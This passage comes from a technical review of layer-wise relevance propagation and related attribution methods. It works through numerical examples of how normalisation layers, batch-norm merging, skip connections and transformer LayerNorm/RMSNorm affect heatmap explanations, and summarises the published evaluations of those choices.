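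Some later papers accept the criticism and build on it. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) starts from the finding that root points can lie outside the locally linear region and tries to choose better ones. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reinterprets the heatmaps, arguing that they represent the information in the input that the network uses for its decision, not a score for each input. This would make the CLEVR heatmaps correct, since they mark the object the network must look at. But they would no longer divide the output for one particular answer among the inputs, as a Taylor decomposition is supposed to.

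Sixt and Landgraf say they see no way to repair DTD. They recommend methods with a simpler rationale, such as finding which information one can delete from an input without changing the output. Sarpong and Commey are less categorical. They list failing such sanity checks as a typical risk of methods that modify the backward pass, and advise researchers to state which modification they used.

### Checks for a particular network

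A practitioner can test the root points by taking an active neuron with substantial relevance, computing its root point from the search direction, and moving slightly back towards the data so that the neuron stays on. They can then run the rest of the network from that point and compare the gradient there with the gradient at the data. A stricter test compares which neurons are on at the two points. If the same neurons are on at both, the points lie in the same linear region, because the inputs that produce a given pattern of active neurons form a convex set.

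If the patterns differ, the expansion may still be valid for that neuron. One can check by recomputing the ratio of the neuron's relevance to its activation near the root, since the training-free method assumes that this ratio is constant. In the $\min(x, 1)$ network, the ratio for $a_1$ is $\frac{1}{2}$ at the data and 1 near the root, so the assumption fails. The check takes a separate run for each neuron, so on a large network it is more practical to check a random sample.

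Changing the explained class takes only one more backward pass. This check works best on images with objects from two classes in different places. The heatmaps are easier to compare when both are rescaled to the same total. With mixed rules, rescaling each cell of the last convolutional grid separately also helps, because it shows whether the class affects the detail or only the brightness of the cells. Nearly identical heatmaps are a clear warning, but different heatmaps are weaker evidence of a good explanation because noise also makes heatmaps differ.

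One can measure how far the propagation matrices have converged by computing the singular values of their product. These values measure how strongly the product stretches vectors in different directions, and a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. In the two-neuron example, the largest singular value is 3.4 times the second largest after one layer and 126 times after four.

The full matrix is too large to construct for most image classifiers, so Sixt and colleagues use the random-vector test instead. The test starts the backward pass from several random vectors at a chosen layer and compares the resulting relevances by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, since convergence can also leave two vectors pointing in opposite directions. Repeating this from different layers shows where the information disappears. If vectors that start at the output are almost parallel at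 the input, but vectors that start at a middle layer are not, the heatmap still depends on the middle layers but hardly on the final decision.

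## Passing relevance through local response and batch normalisation

Besides layers that compute weighted sums, many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to make training faster and more stable. Montavon and colleagues skipped these layers when explaining CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. Skipping them is simple, but it loses information if the rescaling affects which inputs matter.

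### A divisor that depends on the neighbours

Local response normalisation, which both of those networks use, divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations around it:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^c} .$$

The sum runs over $x_k$ and its neighbours, and $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. With $b = c = 1$ and two activations of 1, the first activation is normalised to $y_1 = \frac{1}{3}$.

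The standard rules need a contribution $x_i w_{ik}$ from every input, but here the neighbour $x_2$ has no weight and affects $y_1$ only by enlarging the divisor. The usual workaround, the constant-scale treatment, holds the divisor fixed and gives all the relevance of $y_1$ to $x_1$, so the explanation can't show that $x_2$ suppressed $x_1$.

The simplest Taylor expansions don't work well either. At the origin the slopes are 1 and 0, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1, three times the output. Gradient×input uses the slopes at the data point, $\frac{1}{9}$ and $-\frac{2}{9}$, and its attributions sum to $-\frac{1}{9}$ although the output is positive.

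Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, proposed a better reference: the input at which only the neuron being normalised fires and all its neighbours are zero. Write $D = 1 + b\sum_i x_i^2$. The derivative with respect to a neighbour $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_j} = -2bc\, \frac{x_k x_j}{D^{c+1}} .$$

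The derivative with respect to a neighbour $x_j$ contains the factor $x_j$, so it is zero at the reference input, where the neighbours are zero. Expanding there therefore gives the neighbours no relevance. The first-order term for $x_k$ is also zero, because $x_k$ has the same value at the actual input and the reference input. Only the constant term is left, $x_k / (1 + b x_k^2)^c$, which is 0.5 in the example.

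Binder and colleagues instead expand at the actual input and use the expansion to estimate the output at the reference input. Rearranging gives

$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{D^{c+1}} .$$

As in gradient×input, the derivatives are evaluated at the data point and the displacements are measured from another point, but here the two points differ only in the neighbours' values. The first term belongs to $x_k$ and each of the others to one neighbour. In the example, the terms are 0.5 and −0.222, which sum to 0.278. Dividing both by this sum gives shares that add up to 1, so one unit of relevance at $y_1$ becomes 1.8 for $x_1$ and −0.8 for $x_2$. If $y_1$ has positive relevance, $x_2$ receives negative relevance, which is consistent with its suppressing $y_1$.

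The result depends on giving the whole constant term to $x_k$. For general nonlinear neurons, Binder and colleagues suggest spreading that term equally over the inputs. In the example, this would give 0.25 to $x_1$ and 0.028 to $x_2$, or shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the neighbour $x_2$ would receive positive relevance even though it lowered the output.

### How accurate the expansion is

The exact output is 0.333, so the estimate of 0.278 is too low. We can measure the neighbour's effect without any derivatives by setting it to zero: the output rises from 0.333 to 0.5, so the effect is −0.167 and not −0.222. The exact shares would be 1.5 and −0.5. The error changes direction as the neighbour gets stronger:

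| $x_2$ | Exact output | First-order estimate | First-order shares of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Exact shares of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 1.8, −0.8 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.351 | 1.42, −0.42 | 5.5, −4.5 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.481 | 1.04, −0.04 | 51, −50 |

A neighbour of 10 removes 98% of the output but gets almost no relevance, because the output has levelled off near zero there and its slope is tiny. But the exact shares split one unit of relevance into 51 and −50, and such large cancelling amounts make heatmaps noisy. The first-order shares can't grow this large. With $c = 1$, the negative terms add up to at most half the positive one, so $x_k$ gets at most 2 and the neighbours together get no less than −1.

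Adding the second-order term makes the estimate worse in the example. The second derivative with respect to $x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ is $\frac{2}{27}$, and subtracting half of it, 0.037, lowers the estimate from 0.278 to 0.241, further from 0.333. The series does converge here, as the third order brings the estimate to 0.290 and the fourth to 0.335. Binder and colleagues left higher orders to future work. The later papers discussed below don't address them, probably because most new image classifiers switched to batch normalisation.

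### The perturbation tests

Binder and colleagues compared their expansion with the constant-scale treatment in a perturbation test that replaced pixels with random colours. A smaller area under the score curve is better. They first used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to check that the heatmaps carried information. Replacing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the score faster than replacing pixels in random order, and replacing the lowest-ranked first lowered it more slowly.

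They then averaged the areas over 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With LRP-ε in the other layers ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the expansion reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47. With LRP-αβ ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$), it reduced the area from 56.13 to 53.82. Both are improvements of about 4%. Switching between LRP-ε and LRP-αβ changed the area by about 19, so on this network the rule for the other layers mattered much more than the treatment of the normalisation.

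For ImageNet and MIT Places, a dataset of scenes, they published only differences between areas. Negative numbers favour the Taylor expansion:

| Rule in the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| LRP-ε, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| LRP-ε, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 8.47 | 5.34 |
| LRP-αβ, $\beta = 1$ | 0.29 | −0.39 |
| LRP-αβ, $\beta = 0$ | 1.98 | −1.06 |

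The expansion improved the heatmaps a lot at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which also gave the best heatmaps overall. (A second table in the paper implies that the gains for these two values are swapped, but both are large.) At $\varepsilon = 100$ it made the heatmaps worse, and with LRP-αβ it made little difference. Binder and colleagues relate this to smoothing. A large $\varepsilon$ suppresses small contributions, and LRP-αβ gives smooth heatmaps anyway, so a better normalisation rule has less fine detail to improve. The expansion therefore helps only with particular combinations of rules.

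### Merging batch normalisation into a linear layer

Batch normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of each activation. During training, the network computes them from the current batch of examples. At test time it uses stored values $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the layer computes

$$y = \gamma\, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale and $\beta$ a learned shift. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in LRP-αβ.) Each output depends on one input and some constants. The neighbours have no influence, and a first-order expansion is exact everywhere. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, keeps computing its statistics from the current input and does not simplify in this way.

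Even so, batch normalisation affects explanations. It adds a constant, and a negative $\gamma$ reverses the sign of everything that passes through. One common answer is to remove the layer by merging it into a neighbouring linear layer. Suppose the linear layer comes first and computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Substituting $z$ into the normalisation gives

$$y = \sum_i \frac{\gamma w_i}{\sigma}\, x_i + \left( \beta + \gamma\, \frac{b - \mu}{\sigma} \right) .$$

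This is a single linear layer with weights $w'_i = \gamma w_i / \sigma$ and the bias in brackets. If the normalisation comes first, each input $i$ has its own statistics, and the merged parameters of output neuron $j$ are

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_i w_{ij}}{\sigma_i}, \qquad b'_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij} \left( \beta_i - \frac{\gamma_i \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \right) .$$

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) derives both versions. In a convolutional layer, all positions in a channel share statistics, so merging batch normalisation into the layer still gives a convolution.

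Merging also helps when the normalisation follows a ReLU. The $z^+$ rule assumes non-negative inputs, but normalised activations can be negative. For example, an activation of 1 becomes −1 if the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. After the merge, the linear layer takes the ReLU activations as its inputs, and these are non-negative.

### One function, several explanations

Merging batch normalisation into the preceding linear layer does not change the network's function, but it can change the explanation completely. For example, a linear layer with inputs $(2, 1)$, weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias outputs $4 - 1 = 3$. Batch normalisation with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of −1 and a shift of 2 turns this into $-\frac{3 - 1}{2} + 2 = 1$. The merged layer has weights $(-1, 0.5)$ and a bias of 2.5, and it also outputs $-2 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 1$.

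With a relevance of 1 at the output, the attributions are:

| Treatment of the normalisation | Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance passed unchanged | $z^+$ | 1 | 0 | – |
| Merged, no relevance for the bias | $z^+$ | 0 | 1 | – |
| Merged, bias counted as an input | $z^+$ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Relevance passed unchanged | LRP-0 | 1.33 | −0.33 | – |
| Merged, no relevance for the bias | LRP-0 | 1.33 | −0.33 | – |
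| Merged, bias counted as an input | LRP-0 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Under the $z^+$ rule, passing relevance unchanged credits $x_1$, while merging credits $x_2$. Setting each input to zero in turn shows that merging credits the right one. The output rises from 1 to 3 without $x_1$ and falls to 0.5 without $x_2$, so $x_1$ opposes the output and $x_2$ supports it. Passing relevance unchanged ignores the negative scale, so it treats the linear layer's positive contribution, 4, as evidence for the output, even though that contribution lowered it.

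The LRP-0 rows show that merging alone isn't always enough. Merging multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same factor, $\gamma / \sigma$, which cancels when LRP-0 divides each contribution by the sum of all contributions. If the bias gets no relevance, the merged layer therefore gives the same wrong signs as before. Counting the bias as an input corrects the signs, and the attributions then match the effects of setting each input to zero. But the bias then receives more relevance than the whole output, and the relevances of the two actual inputs sum to −1.5.

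An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradient×input is implementation invariant because equal functions have equal gradients, but many propagation rules are not. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives $z^+$ as an example and notes that batch normalisation can also be converted into a 1-by-1 convolution, which keeps it as a separate linear layer. The evaluation merges the layers instead, so its $z^+$ results are for the merged form of each network.

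Relevance can depend on how a network computes a function even without normalisation layers, so merging batch normalisation doesn't always remove this dependence. For positive inputs, a network can compute $f = x_1$ as $h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$ are hidden ReLU neurons. At $(2, 1)$ the output is 2. The $z^+$ rule passes all of it to $h_1$, which gives 1.33 to $x_1$ and 0.67 to $x_2$, although the function doesn't depend on $x_2$. If a single neuron computes the same function, the rule gives 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

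### Keeping the normalisation as a layer

The alternative to merging is to give batch normalisation its own rule. Park and colleagues split its output into a part that scales with the input, $\gamma x / \sigma$, and a constant part, $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$. In the example, these are −1.5 and 2.5. Their method passes the first part back to the sensors that produced it and keeps the second in the separate bias component, so the constant is not attributed to any sensor.

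LRP-ε with a very small $\varepsilon$ gives the same split if it counts the constant as an input. The linear layer's output then gets a relevance of −1.5. Applying LRP-0 to the linear layer gives the inputs −2 and 0.5, as in the merged layer with its bias counted. Applying $z^+$ instead gives them −1.5 and 0, so the support from $x_2$ disappears. Keeping the layers separate therefore matches merging only with some rules for the linear layer.

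If the scaled part and the constant nearly cancel, this split again produces large relevances of opposite sign. Sharing relevance in proportion to absolute size avoids this. In the example, it gives $\frac{1.5}{4} = 0.375$ to the normalisation's input and 0.625 to the constant. But it hides the reversal of sign, and $x_1$ again gets positive relevance in the layer below. Researchers who tried several published rules on these layers found that some intuitive choices do badly on widely used networks, even though batch normalisation is a simple function.

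### Evidence for merging

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with passing relevance unchanged on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, judging the heatmaps by eye. In a convolutional network for digits, merging made little difference, apart from slightly reducing the relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. In a CIFAR-10 network with seven convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation, merging increased the contrast between object and background. The improvement was largest for pictures with varied backgrounds, where passing relevance unchanged gave poor heatmaps.

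Neither treatment worked for digit classifiers made only of fully connected layers. With batch normalisation, the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image, whether the normalisation came before or after the activation. A similar network without batch normalisation gave good heatmaps. All of these networks classified between 97% and 99% of the digits correctly, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the failure. Guillemot and colleagues suspect that the digits' fixed position in the image plays a part, and advise caution with such networks.

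Rewriting a network in an equivalent form before applying the rules is called canonization. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes it as usually applied to batch normalisation and skip connections. According to *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022), earlier work had examined its usefulness only qualitatively. That paper measured the effect on VGG-16 and ResNet18 with batch normalisation and reports that canonization improved rule-based explanations on both.

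Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, compared explanations with and without canonization on further architectures, and combined this with a search over rule settings. It makes sense to study the two together because the benefit of merging depends on the rule, as the example shows. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* also searched over this choice, testing both merging the layers and applying the convolutions' rule to batch normalisation.

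These measurements show whether explanations score better after merging, but they don't establish that the merged form is the only correct one. If everyone canonizes in the same way, two people who wrote the same network differently will get the same heatmap, but that heatmap may still not be faithful.

### Where merging gets difficult

Merging becomes harder when the normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the edges of its input with zeros, because the network adds these zeros after normalising. Suppose the normalisation subtracts 2 and the filter adds up three neighbouring values. The inputs 3, 5 and 4 become 1, 3 and 2, and the output at the left edge is $0 + 1 + 3 = 4$. The merged filter has a bias of −6, so at the edge it would give $0 + 3 + 5 - 6 = 2$. The correct bias is −4 at the edges and −6 elsewhere. Pahde and colleagues explain why the merged bias must vary with position.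 Another solution is to pad with 2, the value that the normalisation turns into zero.

In DenseNet, a classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. One can't merge two linear steps across a ReLU, so Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU first. With a positive scale, this uses the identity

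$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right) = \gamma\,\frac{\max(x, \tau) - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \tau = \mu - \frac{\beta\sigma}{\gamma} .$$

If the normalisation subtracts 2 before a ReLU, the result $\max(0, x - 2)$ equals $\max(x, 2) - 2$, so the normalisation can be moved after the activation and merged with the next convolution. An inactive neuron then outputs 2 instead of 0, and the merged bias cancels this. If the bias gets no relevance, the $z^+$ rule can give relevance to a neuron that contributed nothing in the original network.

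### Skip connections

Residual networks such as ResNet also contain skip connections, which carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the block's output. Merging removes the batch normalisation inside the block, but the backward pass must still divide relevance between the two branches where they meet.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compare several ways of doing this. Suppose the skip connection delivers 4, the block delivers −3, and their sum of 1 has a relevance of 1:

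| Division | Skip connection | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the block | 0 | 1 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By absolute size | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| By contribution, as in LRP-0 | 4 | −3 |

Splitting relevance equally between the skip connection and the residual block does not account for the values the network computed. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, so the relevance that follows the skip connection every time would always be $\frac{1}{65{,}536}$ of the total. Sending all the relevance to the block leaves out the input that the skip connection passed on unchanged. Otsuki and colleagues divided relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms, which conserves it and avoids large cancelling amounts. However, this gives positive relevance to a block that lowered the sum.

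They tested the method with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. They report that it scored better than the comparison methods on a test that both adds and removes pixels in order of attribution. Their experiments also support sending relevance through the skip connections and splitting it according to absolute size. However, they pass relevance unchanged through batch normalisation, so the method can make the sign error in the example above. They also round the heatmap values to eight levels because the raw heatmaps put too much relevance on unimportant regions. The raw attributions add up to the explained output, but the rounded ones generally do not.

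To avoid small denominators, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) multiplies relevance by weights and activations at each layer and divides only by the number of connections, so the total is correct up to a common factor. A block with several layers multiplies its relevance several times, while the skip connection leaves it unchanged. The two branches therefore arrive on different scales, and adding them directly produces artefacts. The method rescales both before adding them, and this is the only step where it may still divide by a small number.

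## Passing relevance through LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Transformers use LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Unlike batch normalisation, these layers can't be merged into a neighbouring linear layer, because their divisors depend on the current activations.

### Why gradient×input sums to zero

Both layers treat each token separately. For a token with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, RMSNorm divides by the root mean square $r$:

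$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon} .$$

Here $g_i$ is a learned gain and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ before dividing by the standard deviation, and then adds a learned shift $\beta_i$:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_i .$$

Without $\varepsilon$, doubling all the activations also doubles $r$, so the output of RMSNorm stays the same. In general $y_i(sx) = y_i(x)$ for any positive $s$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$, gives

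$$\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = 0 .$$

The terms of this sum are the gradient×input attributions, so the attributions sum to zero whatever the output is. The same argument holds for LayerNorm, because doubling the activations doubles both $x_i - \mu$ and $\sigma$. The shift $\beta_i$ remains in the output, but it doesn't depend on the inputs, so only a method that gives biases their own attributions can account for it.

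Attributions that always sum to zero do not divide the output among the inputs. The zero total is still correct in one sense, because scaling all the inputs down together does not change the output until they are so small that $\varepsilon$ matters.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how much relevance survives when $\varepsilon$ is not zero. For LayerNorm without its gain and shift,

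$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \sigma^2} \sum_i R(y_i) .$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance passes through the layer. The attributions to the input of a whole transformer need not sum to zero, because skip connections carry activations around the normalisation layers, but they can still be badly wrong. In a graph transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the gradient×input totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were supposed to explain.

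### What the divisor contributes

Suppose RMSNorm receives the activations $(3, 4)$, with gains of 1 and a negligible $\varepsilon$. The root mean square is $\sqrt{12.5} = 3.536$, so the outputs are 0.849 and 1.131. The derivatives of the first output are 0.181 and −0.136. Multiplying them by 3 and 4 gives attributions of 0.543 and −0.543.

To see where the cancellation comes from, write $s_j = x_j^2 / \sum_k x_k^2$ for input $j$'s share of the sum of squares. The exact gradient passes relevance through RMSNorm as

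$$R(x_j) = R(y_j) - s_j \sum_i R(y_i) .$$

The first term comes from the numerator and the second from the divisor. In the example, the shares are 0.36 for $x_1$ and 0.64 for $x_2$. The numerator adds 0.849 to the relevance of $x_1$. The divisor subtracts 0.306 from the relevance of $x_1$ and 0.543 from that of $x_2$, which also total 0.849.

A language model has thousands of activations per token, so the divisor usually has little effect on any one of them, but the relevance lost across all of them adds up to the total. With 4,096 activations of equal size, for example, each loses $\frac{1}{4{,}096}$ of the total relevance.

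### Holding the divisor constant

Ali and colleagues remove the second term by treating the divisor as a fixed number during the backward pass. RMSNorm then multiplies each activation by a constant, so all the relevance of $y_i$ goes to $x_i$. The example's attributions become 0.849 and 0, which sum to the output.

They derived the treatment for LayerNorm, where fixing the divisor leaves a linear layer that subtracts the mean. Its weights are proportional to $\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Applying LRP-0 to this layer gives

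$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\; R(y_j) .$$

The divisor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the rule, so it cancels. (Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens. In standard LayerNorm, which Atad and colleagues write out in matrix form, the mean runs over the features of a single token.)

Users can apply this rule without programming it themselves, because automatic differentiation libraries have a "detach" function, which keeps a number's value but blocks gradients from passing through it. They detach the divisor in every normalisation layer and then run ordinary gradient×input. The model's output stays the same, and the backward pass takes no longer than before.

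The justification for this treatment is that it conserves relevance. When Ali and colleagues replaced the gradient's rules for attention and LayerNorm with rules that conserve relevance by construction, total relevance tracked the outputs of their two test models much more closely. They attributed the small remaining discrepancies to biases in the linear layers. The treatment ignores any effect an activation has through the divisor, including its effect on the other activations.

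### The identity rule

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, uses an even simpler rule for normalisation:

$$R(x_i) = R(y_i) .$$

For RMSNorm this is the same as holding the divisor constant. The gains make no difference, because each output depends on only one input once the divisor is fixed.

One can derive the identity rule from a Taylor expansion with a bias term. Write the normalisation without its gain as

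$$\frac{x_i}{r(x)} = \sum_j J_{ij}(\tilde x)\, x_j + b_i ,$$

where $J_{ij}(\tilde x)$ are the derivatives at the expansion point and $b_i$ is whatever the linear terms leave out. At the data point, the linear terms sum to zero and $b_i$ is the entire output, so a proportional division has nothing to work with. At the origin, $r = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The derivative of output $i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and its other derivatives are zero. Only $x_i$ has a linear term, so it gets all the relevance that the linear terms share.

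This expansion is a very poor approximation. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the linear term for $x_1 = 3$ is about 949 and the bias term about −948, while the output is 0.849. Counting the bias as an input would give it a huge negative relevance. The expansion therefore supports giving the relevance only to $x_i$, but the amount comes from requiring conservation, not from the Taylor terms.

### How subtracting the mean changes the result

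The two treatments can differ for LayerNorm, because every output depends on every input through the mean. Take the activations $(1, 2, 6)$, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16. The third output is $3 / 2.16 = 1.39$. Adding 100 to every activation leaves this output unchanged, but not all of its explanations:

| Activations | Treatment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
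| (1, 2, 6) | Exact gradient | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 6) | Constant scale | −0.15 | −0.31 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| (1, 2, 6) | Identity rule | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| (101, 102, 106) | Exact gradient | 4.45 | −5.62 | 1.17 | 0 |
| (101, 102, 106) | Constant scale | −15.59 | −15.74 | 32.71 | 1.39 |
| (101, 102, 106) | Identity rule | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The constant-scale treatment gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ negative relevance because they raise the mean, which lowers the third output. But it measures every activation from zero, so an offset that LayerNorm removes produces large attributions of opposite sign. The identity rule avoids these attributions but hides the effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the mean.

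The two rules also treat the shift differently. If the layer adds $\beta_3 = 0.5$, the third output rises to 1.89. Gradient×input with a detached divisor still assigns 1.39 to the inputs and the remaining 0.5 to the bias, whereas the identity rule assigns the full 1.89 to $x_3$.

A user can also apply the identity rule to only the division, and LRP-0 to the mean subtraction, which reproduces the constant-scale treatment exactly. Someone who reports using "the identity rule" for LayerNorm should therefore specify which steps it covers. RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean or add a shift, so it doesn't have this ambiguity.

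### Correcting the gradient in every layer

The same treatment follows from a more general condition. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, look for attributions to the inputs and biases that together equal the output:

$$f(x) = \sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k} .$$

Mehri and colleagues call a function FullGrad-complete if its FullGrad attributions sum to its output. Networks made of linear layers, ReLU, skip connections and batch normalisation have this property almost everywhere. If two such functions are multiplied, the attributions sum to twice the output, just as gradient×input counts the product $x_1 x_2$ twice. If one is divided by the other, the attributions sum to zero. LayerNorm's divisor is not FullGrad-complete, but Mehri and colleagues prove that the sum still approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

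LibraGrad repairs the backward pass in two ways. Where two branches are multiplied, it halves the gradient through each if both are complete, and blocks the gradient through a branch that isn't. For LayerNorm it blocks the gradient through the divisor, which is the same as treating the scale as constant. LibraGrad therefore adds nothing new for normalisation, but it also corrects attention, gated activations and layers that multiply two branches.

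With all these corrections and the biases included, the attributions matched the output on all seven vision transformers tested, with an error of 0.0. The average error was 11.0 for ordinary FullGrad and 216.1 for Ali and colleagues' method, which had an error of 1,233.1 on EVA2-S. Much of the EVA2-S error probably arises because the model has layers that multiply two branches, and an uncorrected product doubles the relevance passing through it. Correcting the normalisation layers alone doesn't guarantee conservation in the whole network.

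Integrated gradients should avoid the problem, but in the same test it missed the correct total by 6.2 on average. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability and prove that no approximation with a fixed number of steps can avoid it. Such an error can arise with RMSNorm. Along the line from zero to $(3, 4)$, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the first output reaches 0.848 after one fiftieth of the distance. With 50 evenly spaced sample points ending at the data point, nearly all the rise happens before the first sample, so the attributions sum to about 0.002 instead of 0.849.

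### Propagating one operation at a time

DynamicLRP, introduced in *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), assigns a propagation rule to each basic operation, such as addition or multiplication, rather than to each kind of layer. It follows the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for calculating gradients.

A program can calculate RMSNorm by squaring the activations, averaging the squares, taking the reciprocal of the square root, and multiplying the result by the activations. A rule needs the values of the squares to divide relevance among them, but PyTorch doesn't store the inputs of an average because the gradient doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones dividing the relevance, continues down the computation graph until it finds an operation with stored values, and recomputes the missing ones from there. Lee and Millan Arias call such a postponed calculation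 a promise.

If we split the layer into operations, we still have to choose how to treat the divisor in the multiplication $x_1 \times \frac{1}{r}$. Sending all the relevance to $x_1$ gives 0.849 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as before. If we instead split it equally between the two factors, $\frac{1}{r}$ gets 0.424, which we divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in proportion to their squares, 9 and 16. This gives totals of 0.577 for $x_1$ and 0.272 for $x_2$. They sum to the output, but $x_2$ gets positive relevance even though it made the first output smaller.

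DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models. Coverage was complete for the language model families Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which use RMSNorm. Coverage measures how often a rule exists, not whether the rule gives a faithful explanation. DynamicLRP also has a separate rule for PyTorch's single-operation version of LayerNorm, so the rules that apply to a normalisation layer can depend on how the programmer wrote it.

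On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a perturbation test, while gradient×input scored about zero. DynamicLRP was faster (9.7 images per second versus 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB versus 0.96 GB). Lee and Millan Arias had set DynamicLRP's rules to behave like AttnLRP's, so the equal scores are evidence that the implementation works but don't test a different treatment of normalisation.

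### When the divisor decides the output

Treating the scale as constant hides suppression through the divisor, as it does with local response normalisation. This is the main objection to the treatment, because suppression can decide the answer. Suppose a classifier applies RMSNorm to two activations and answers "yes" if the first output is above 1. Nothing after the normalisation uses the second output. With activations of $(3, 0)$, the first output is 1.414 and the answer is "yes". Raising the second activation to 4 lowers the first output to 0.849 and changes the answer to "no".

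The second activation is the only reason the answer changed, but the constant-scale treatment gives it no relevance and gives 0.849 to $x_1$, which is evidence for "yes". A user reading these attributions would see no evidence for "no". The identity rule gives the same result.

The exact gradient does give $x_2$ a negative attribution, but its size can be misleading:

| $x_2$, with $x_1 = 3$ | First output | Exact gradient for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Constant scale for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Change in output due to $x_2$ |
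|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.402 | 0.024, −0.024 | 1.402, 0 | −0.012 |
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.543, −0.543 | 0.849, 0 | −0.566 |
| 40 | 0.106 | 0.105, −0.105 | 0.106, 0 | −1.308 |

The last column shows how much the output changes from its value when $x_2$ is zero. At $x_2 = 4$ the exact gradient comes close to that change. At 40, $x_2$ has reduced the output by more than 90%, but the gradient attributes only −0.105 to it because the output has levelled off. The expansion for local response normalisation fails in the same way when a neighbour is very strong.

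The usual reply is that the exact gradient cancels the signal one wants to explain. In the first row, $x_1$ produces nearly all of the output of 1.402 but gets only 0.024, because the divisor's term almost cancels the numerator's. Mehri and colleagues call the negative signals that reach a denominator "counterproductive" for this reason. The problem gets worse when relevance passes through successive normalisation layers, since each layer cancels most of the relevance that reaches it.

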